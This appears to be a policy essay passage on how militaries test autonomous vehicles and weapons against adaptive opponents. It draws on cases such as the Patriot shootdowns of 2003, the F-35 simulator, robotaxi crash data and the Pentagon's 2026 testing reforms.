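The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a memorandum on AI that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. A yearly review is an improvement, but it is still slow given Patt's estimate that a new weapon is most effective for about two weeks.

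The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December 2026, so what it will require of testers is unknown.

The memorandum could support either stricter or looser testing. It criticizes earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also calls for rigorous testing, standard test methods within 120 days, and a plan that includes an AI test range if Congress funds it. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This is a demanding standard, since road developers normally claim nothing about performance outside the operational design domain. But the memorandum does not repeat the directive's wording on adaptive adversaries, and the Pentagon may classify some of the test methods.

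A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, concerned that a rapid rewrite could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if the new version shortened testing or sped up fielding (Gallego, 2026).

Compliance with existing guidance is uneven. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey in which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal agencies, questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the three "don't know"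 answers are worrying because the directive relies on monitoring to detect changes in the enemy's methods.

### Stand-in opponents

Testers who cannot get the real opponent use a person, machine or program as a stand-in opponent. The stand-in is often a simulation built from a threat model, and testers can run the simulation thousands of times.

Armed forces also use an opposing force, a unit of soldiers whose job is to fight like the enemy. At the National Training Center in the Californian desert, an American armoured regiment plays the enemy against visiting brigades. During the Cold War, other units played this role there, using Soviet tactics and vehicles altered to look Soviet. Such a unit can surprise its visitors in ways that nobody programmed. But it is supposed to follow the enemy's known doctrine, so it will not normally use methods the enemy has kept secret.

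A red team looks for any way to defeat a system or plan, whether or not the enemy is known to use it. It is the human counterpart of the falsification searches that road engineers run. A red team's results depend heavily on its skill, its budget and the limits its sponsors impose.

An American exercise in 2002, Millennium Challenge, showed how much those limits matter. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid interception, and his missiles and small boats sank 16 warships in the simulation. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do for the rest of the exercise. They argued that they had other ideas to test and had the troops for only a few weeks. This was a fair reason to restart the exercise, but the later rounds gave much less evidence of how the plan would fare against an opponent free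 to adapt.

### The F-35 and its simulated enemies

The F-35, an American fighter jet, has probably undergone the most ambitious test against a simulated opponent. Pilots needed to face large numbers of modern air-defence missiles and enemy fighters at once. American test ranges did not have enough realistic copies of these threats, and flying the jet's most secret tactics in the open would have let other countries watch.

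Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, was developing a simulator for this purpose, but in 2015 the Pentagon switched to a government-built one, the Joint Simulation Environment at a naval air station in Maryland. Pilots sit in replica cockpits that run the jet's own software and fly together against simulated defences.

Building the simulator took years longer than planned. The F-35's formal operational test began in December 2018, but pilots did not complete the required 64 simulated missions until September 2023. The Pentagon could not approve full-rate production until they were done, and it gave approval only in March 2024, more than four years late. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered over 900 of the jets. The most demanding part of the test therefore came too late to affect the decision to buy hundreds of them, although its results could still shape tactics and upgrades.

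Engineers could check the simulated F-35 against recordings of real flights. They could not do the same for most of the simulated enemy, whose missiles and radars they knew largely through intelligence. A good result therefore shows that the jet performs well if the enemy resembles the threat model. Developers of an automated truck would face the same problem, and cheap drones change much faster than large air-defence systems. If a truck's simulator took as long to build as the F-35's, its simulated drones would be several generations out of date when it was finished.

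### Fewer independent testers

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests that imitate combat, and it reports independently of the people who buy the weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and the cut would save more than $300 million a year.

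By February 2026, DOT&E's remaining staff were overseeing only 15 of about 110 active projects on a fast-track route for buying weapons, according to GAO figures reported in Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The armed services still test the other projects themselves, but without DOT&E's independent check. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of the fast-track projects. The figures do not include how many it covered before the staff cut.

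The Pentagon's policies also have gaps that more staff would not close. In December 2025 GAO reported that the department's test rules only partly followed leading practice in product development. Companies that follow it bring testers in early, test repeatedly as a design changes, collect users' opinions throughout, and keep a digital copy of the product to try changes on. An army needs the same practices against an opponent who adapts, because a test at the end of development shows only how the system performs at that time.

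### Two machines that have never met

Even a well-staffed test office could not test against the real opponent's systems. Scharre explains in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that each side can test its own systems, but neither will share its software with an enemy, so nobody can test how the two behave together until they meet.

Online bookselling provides a harmless example. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers asking millions of dollars for the same textbook about flies. One seller's program apparently set its price each day at 0.9983 times the rival's, while the other's set its price at about 1.27 times the rival's. Each rule was reasonable by itself and would have passed a test against a rival whose prices stayed put, but together they raised the price by about 27% a day. The higher price went from $2.2 million to $23.7 million in ten days, before a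 person stepped in.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer apply the point to a crisis in which two armed autonomous fleets watch each other at close range, with only seconds to react. If one machine mistook a glint of sunlight for a missile launch, the fleets could start firing at each other before any person understood what had happened. The two sides could not train together to prevent this, because doing so would reveal how their systems react.

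Robotaxis from rival companies also meet without having seen each other's code. But they follow the same traffic rules, and a bad first encounter probably causes only minor damage, which both companies can study. In war, an army may learn how its systems interact with the enemy's only by losing some of its own, and it doesn't share what it learns with the other side.

Armies have always gone to war without rehearsing against the actual enemy, but soldiers can hesitate when they meet something strange, whereas an automated fleet that shares one flaw may repeat the mistake everywhere within seconds. The lack of testing is most serious at the first encounter, because afterwards each side can study recordings and captured machines. Peacetime rules for encounters, like those the American and Soviet navies agreed on, are most useful just before that first encounter.

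### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system, operating under rules written for a different kind of war, killed three allied airmen during the invasion of Iraq without any enemy deception.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and thought they should have been much tighter given what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, fired, and killed the pilot.

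In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review of Patriot. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and suited to a heavy missile attack, and its crews had learned to trust the software. But Iraq launched only a few ballistic missiles within reach of the batteries, while allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights. With some 60 Patriot units in the area, the board estimated that units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft.

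A system can therefore look safe in tests and still kill its own side. If a unit had two million opportunities to misjudge a friendly jet and did so once in a million, it would be expected to shoot down two. By the rule of three, showing at 95% confidence that the rate was below one in a million would take three million trials without an error, more than any test programme with real aircraft could run.

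In 2003, the missiles Patriot was built to intercept were rare and friendly aircraft were common. When Patriot later had difficulty with Russian missiles, Russia had probably changed how they flew. Both kinds of error come from assuming the wrong distribution of encounters, but engineers could have reduced the 2003 errors with ordinary data on friendly flights.

### Test ranges, simulators and combat

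People who want better military testing disagree about where the evidence should come from. Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues for physical test ranges. Her 2026 paper reports the causes of self-driving car crashes in California in 2023.

| Cause of crash | Share | Did developers anticipate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection, followed by sudden braking | 50% | No |
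| Unexpected actions by others | 33% | No |
| Missed detection | 10% | Yes |
| Planning mistake | 7% | Yes |

Five in six of these crashes were of types that became apparent only after the cars were on real roads. Cummings concludes that armed forces may never find such failures if they test AI weapons only in simulation.

Her main example of an unexpected action is a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed. The Cruise car braked but struck the pedestrian, failed to detect that she was underneath, and then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a common form of safe stop, but here this fallback injured her further because its designers had not imagined the situation.

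The crash shares are for 2023 and are percentages of all crashes, not rates per mile. Cummings is concerned that half of the crashes involved another vehicle running into the back of the automated one, compared with about 30% for human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's lower rate of such crashes for Waymo does not contradict this, because rear-end crashes can make up a larger share of a much smaller total.

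The 33% figure is more relevant to war. It comes from streets where hardly anyone meant harm, whereas an armed opponent acts unexpectedly on purpose. But it supports a slightly different conclusion from Cummings's. Companies discovered these failures by driving millions of miles among the public. A test range would expose the truck to real dust, glare and shadows, which simulations often get wrong, but only to the opponents the testers thought to bring. Ranges are therefore a good way to find faults in the truck's own sensors, but a weaker way to find out what an enemy will do.

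Cummings also argues that no company runs a fully self-driving car, because staff in remote centres help when the software is stuck. That probably understates what the cars do alone, but remote help did contribute to the safety record of robotaxis. A truck whose radio link is jammed could not count on the same help, so its developers would have to test it without any.

Sofia and colleagues at fortiss place more trust in simulation. They want researchers to apply methods that already work in civilian engineering to conditions an enemy creates. For driving software, that means applying search-based tests to jamming and spoofing. In a search-based test, a program varies a situation, keeps the versions that brought the vehicle closest to failure, and varies those again. This resembles the way an opponent looks for weaknesses, so the method needs less change than one based on average traffic.

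Jamming suits this approach quite well. At worst, it removes satellite navigation, so if a truck drives safely with no signal, testers do not need to estimate what the enemy's transmitter can do. Spoofing, which feeds the receiver a false position, is harder to test this way. The truck can easily reject a wildly wrong position because its own wheel sensors contradict it. The dangerous errors are small and plausible, and a search program could look for those. Neither test would cover people on the ground who react to the truck, since their choices have no such physical limit.

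Sofia and colleagues separate what researchers have validated in civilian settings from what is still an unsolved transfer problem under hostile conditions. Their timetable puts adversarial testing in 2026 and 2027, an open benchmark for robustness between 2027 and 2029, and trials of the whole approach under real operational conditions in 2029 and 2030. Because this is still a research plan, an army could not cite it as evidence in a safety case.

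The Pentagon is moving towards judging autonomous systems by how they perform in use. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, which is to set up a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter of 19 October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine "which systems scale, and which are cut". They promised that nobody would declare the new systems ready on paper. The letter gives no start date for operational testing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating the command's first leader.

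Combat is the only test that includes the real opponent, and Project Agincourt's leaders are right to value it. But it comes after the decision to send the system to war, so the army loses vehicles or lives to learn each lesson. The record can also be poor, as it was for Excalibur shells, which Ukrainian crews fired less often as their accuracy fell. A truck that disappears on a road at night may leave no evidence of what stopped it.

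Competitions and exercises are safer, but small ones can easily mislead. If two trucks each have a true 70% chance of completing a mission and each attempts ten, there is a 46% chance that one will complete at least two more than the other. The Pentagon might then, because of luck, buy hundreds of one and cancel the other. Exercises also need a stand-in opponent, so they have the limits that Van Riper ran into in 2002.

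Keeping testing independent is also difficult. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that one joint task force is to handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate proposal would give a similar new command its own authority over operational tests. Keeping testers close to combat units speeds up learning. But people who have to deploy a system soon have a reason to accept weak evidence, and the independent test office that might object has lost half its staff. The Army adds to the time pressure by seeking to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and resupply boats by fiscal 2028.

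Testers could combine the three approaches by repeating simulated searches after every software update, checking the simulator's truck physics on ranges, and using combat reports to correct the simulated enemy. None of these approaches can show, before the first battle, how the opponent will respond to the system itself.

### Road methods that carry over

Some of the road industry's methods remain useful because they do not depend on an opponent behaving well. The safety case is one, provided that its authors state their assumptions about the enemy and say when each one expires. Part of such a list for a supply truck might look like this, with invented entries:

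| Assumption | Basis | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy drones fly no faster than 30 m/s | Tests of a captured drone | A faster drone in any recording, or six months without a new check |
| Drones that lose their radio link fly home | 40 recordings | One recording of a different response, or the start of an offensive |
| People on this road want to avoid a collision | Patrol reports and local traffic video | An attack on the road |
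| A vehicle ahead may stop instantly | Physics | Only a vehicle that reverses |

Road developers also update their assumptions, but a figure such as a maximum braking rate rarely becomes wrong overnight. A military safety case would need someone with the authority to withdraw the truck when one of its listed assumptions fails. Testers could also use the list, since a red team can attack each assumption in it.

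Run-time monitors, which are separate programs that check whether the vehicle's assumptions still hold as it drives, would help with this. If the safe following distance is based on a maximum braking rate of 8 m/s², a monitor can detect a vehicle stopping at 20 m/s² and make the truck leave a longer gap from then on. The monitor should use outside measurements such as speed and distance, because the driving software's own confidence may stay high until it is too late, as KataGo's did.

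False alarms limit how strongly a truck should react to its monitor. Suppose 1 in 1,000 encounters is hostile, and the monitor detects all of those but also raises an alarm in 1 in 100 harmless ones. Over 100,000 encounters, it would raise 100 correct alarms and 999 false ones. If each alarm stopped the truck, the monitor would halt convoys for no reason, and an opponent who learned what triggered it could halt them on purpose. Slowing down, leaving more room or asking an operator is a better response to a single alarm.

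Limits on area, time and numbers rely even less on knowing the enemy. Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attack within the period and area its commander intends, and otherwise to break off or ask an operator. Robotaxis are similarly restricted to an operational design domain, which developers shrink to make failures rarer. Military limits also reduce the harm when a failure does happen, even if every assumption about the opponent is false. Scharre recommends judging an autonomous weapon partly by how much damage it could do before a person regained control.

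For trucks, the most useful limit may be on how many are sent at once. If an army sends 40 trucks together and the enemy has a new way to stop them all, it loses 40, but it would lose only four if it sent them in groups of four and waited for each group to report before sending the next. If each report took an hour, the last group would leave nine hours after the first, which may be too slow for troops short of ammunition. A commander can weigh that delay against the possible loss without estimating how likely the enemy is to have such a method.

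An army could also let a truck's approval lapse after a month unless testers had tried the truck against the opponent's latest known methods. This would keep an old test result from staying in force just because nobody had reviewed it.

All the road methods, including crash rates, remain suitable for encounters with civilians and friendly forces, who do not search for the truck's weaknesses. Engineers can film these encounters, count them and calculate averages. But the data have to come from where the truck will drive, because civilians near a front line may drive without lights, ignore signals, or flee on the wrong side of the road, and robotaxi recordings from Phoenix contain very little of this. An army could record traffic on its own supply routes and set limits from that, as Certad and colleagues did with their campus video, preferably using far more than their three hours of footage.

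Friendly forces are easier still to test against, because the army can set their rules, fit them with transponders and run as many trials as it can afford. The Patriot shootdowns show that these trials should use the mix of friends and enemies that crews will probably meet, rather than the mass attack that planners fear most, and that some friendly vehicles should have transponders that do not work.
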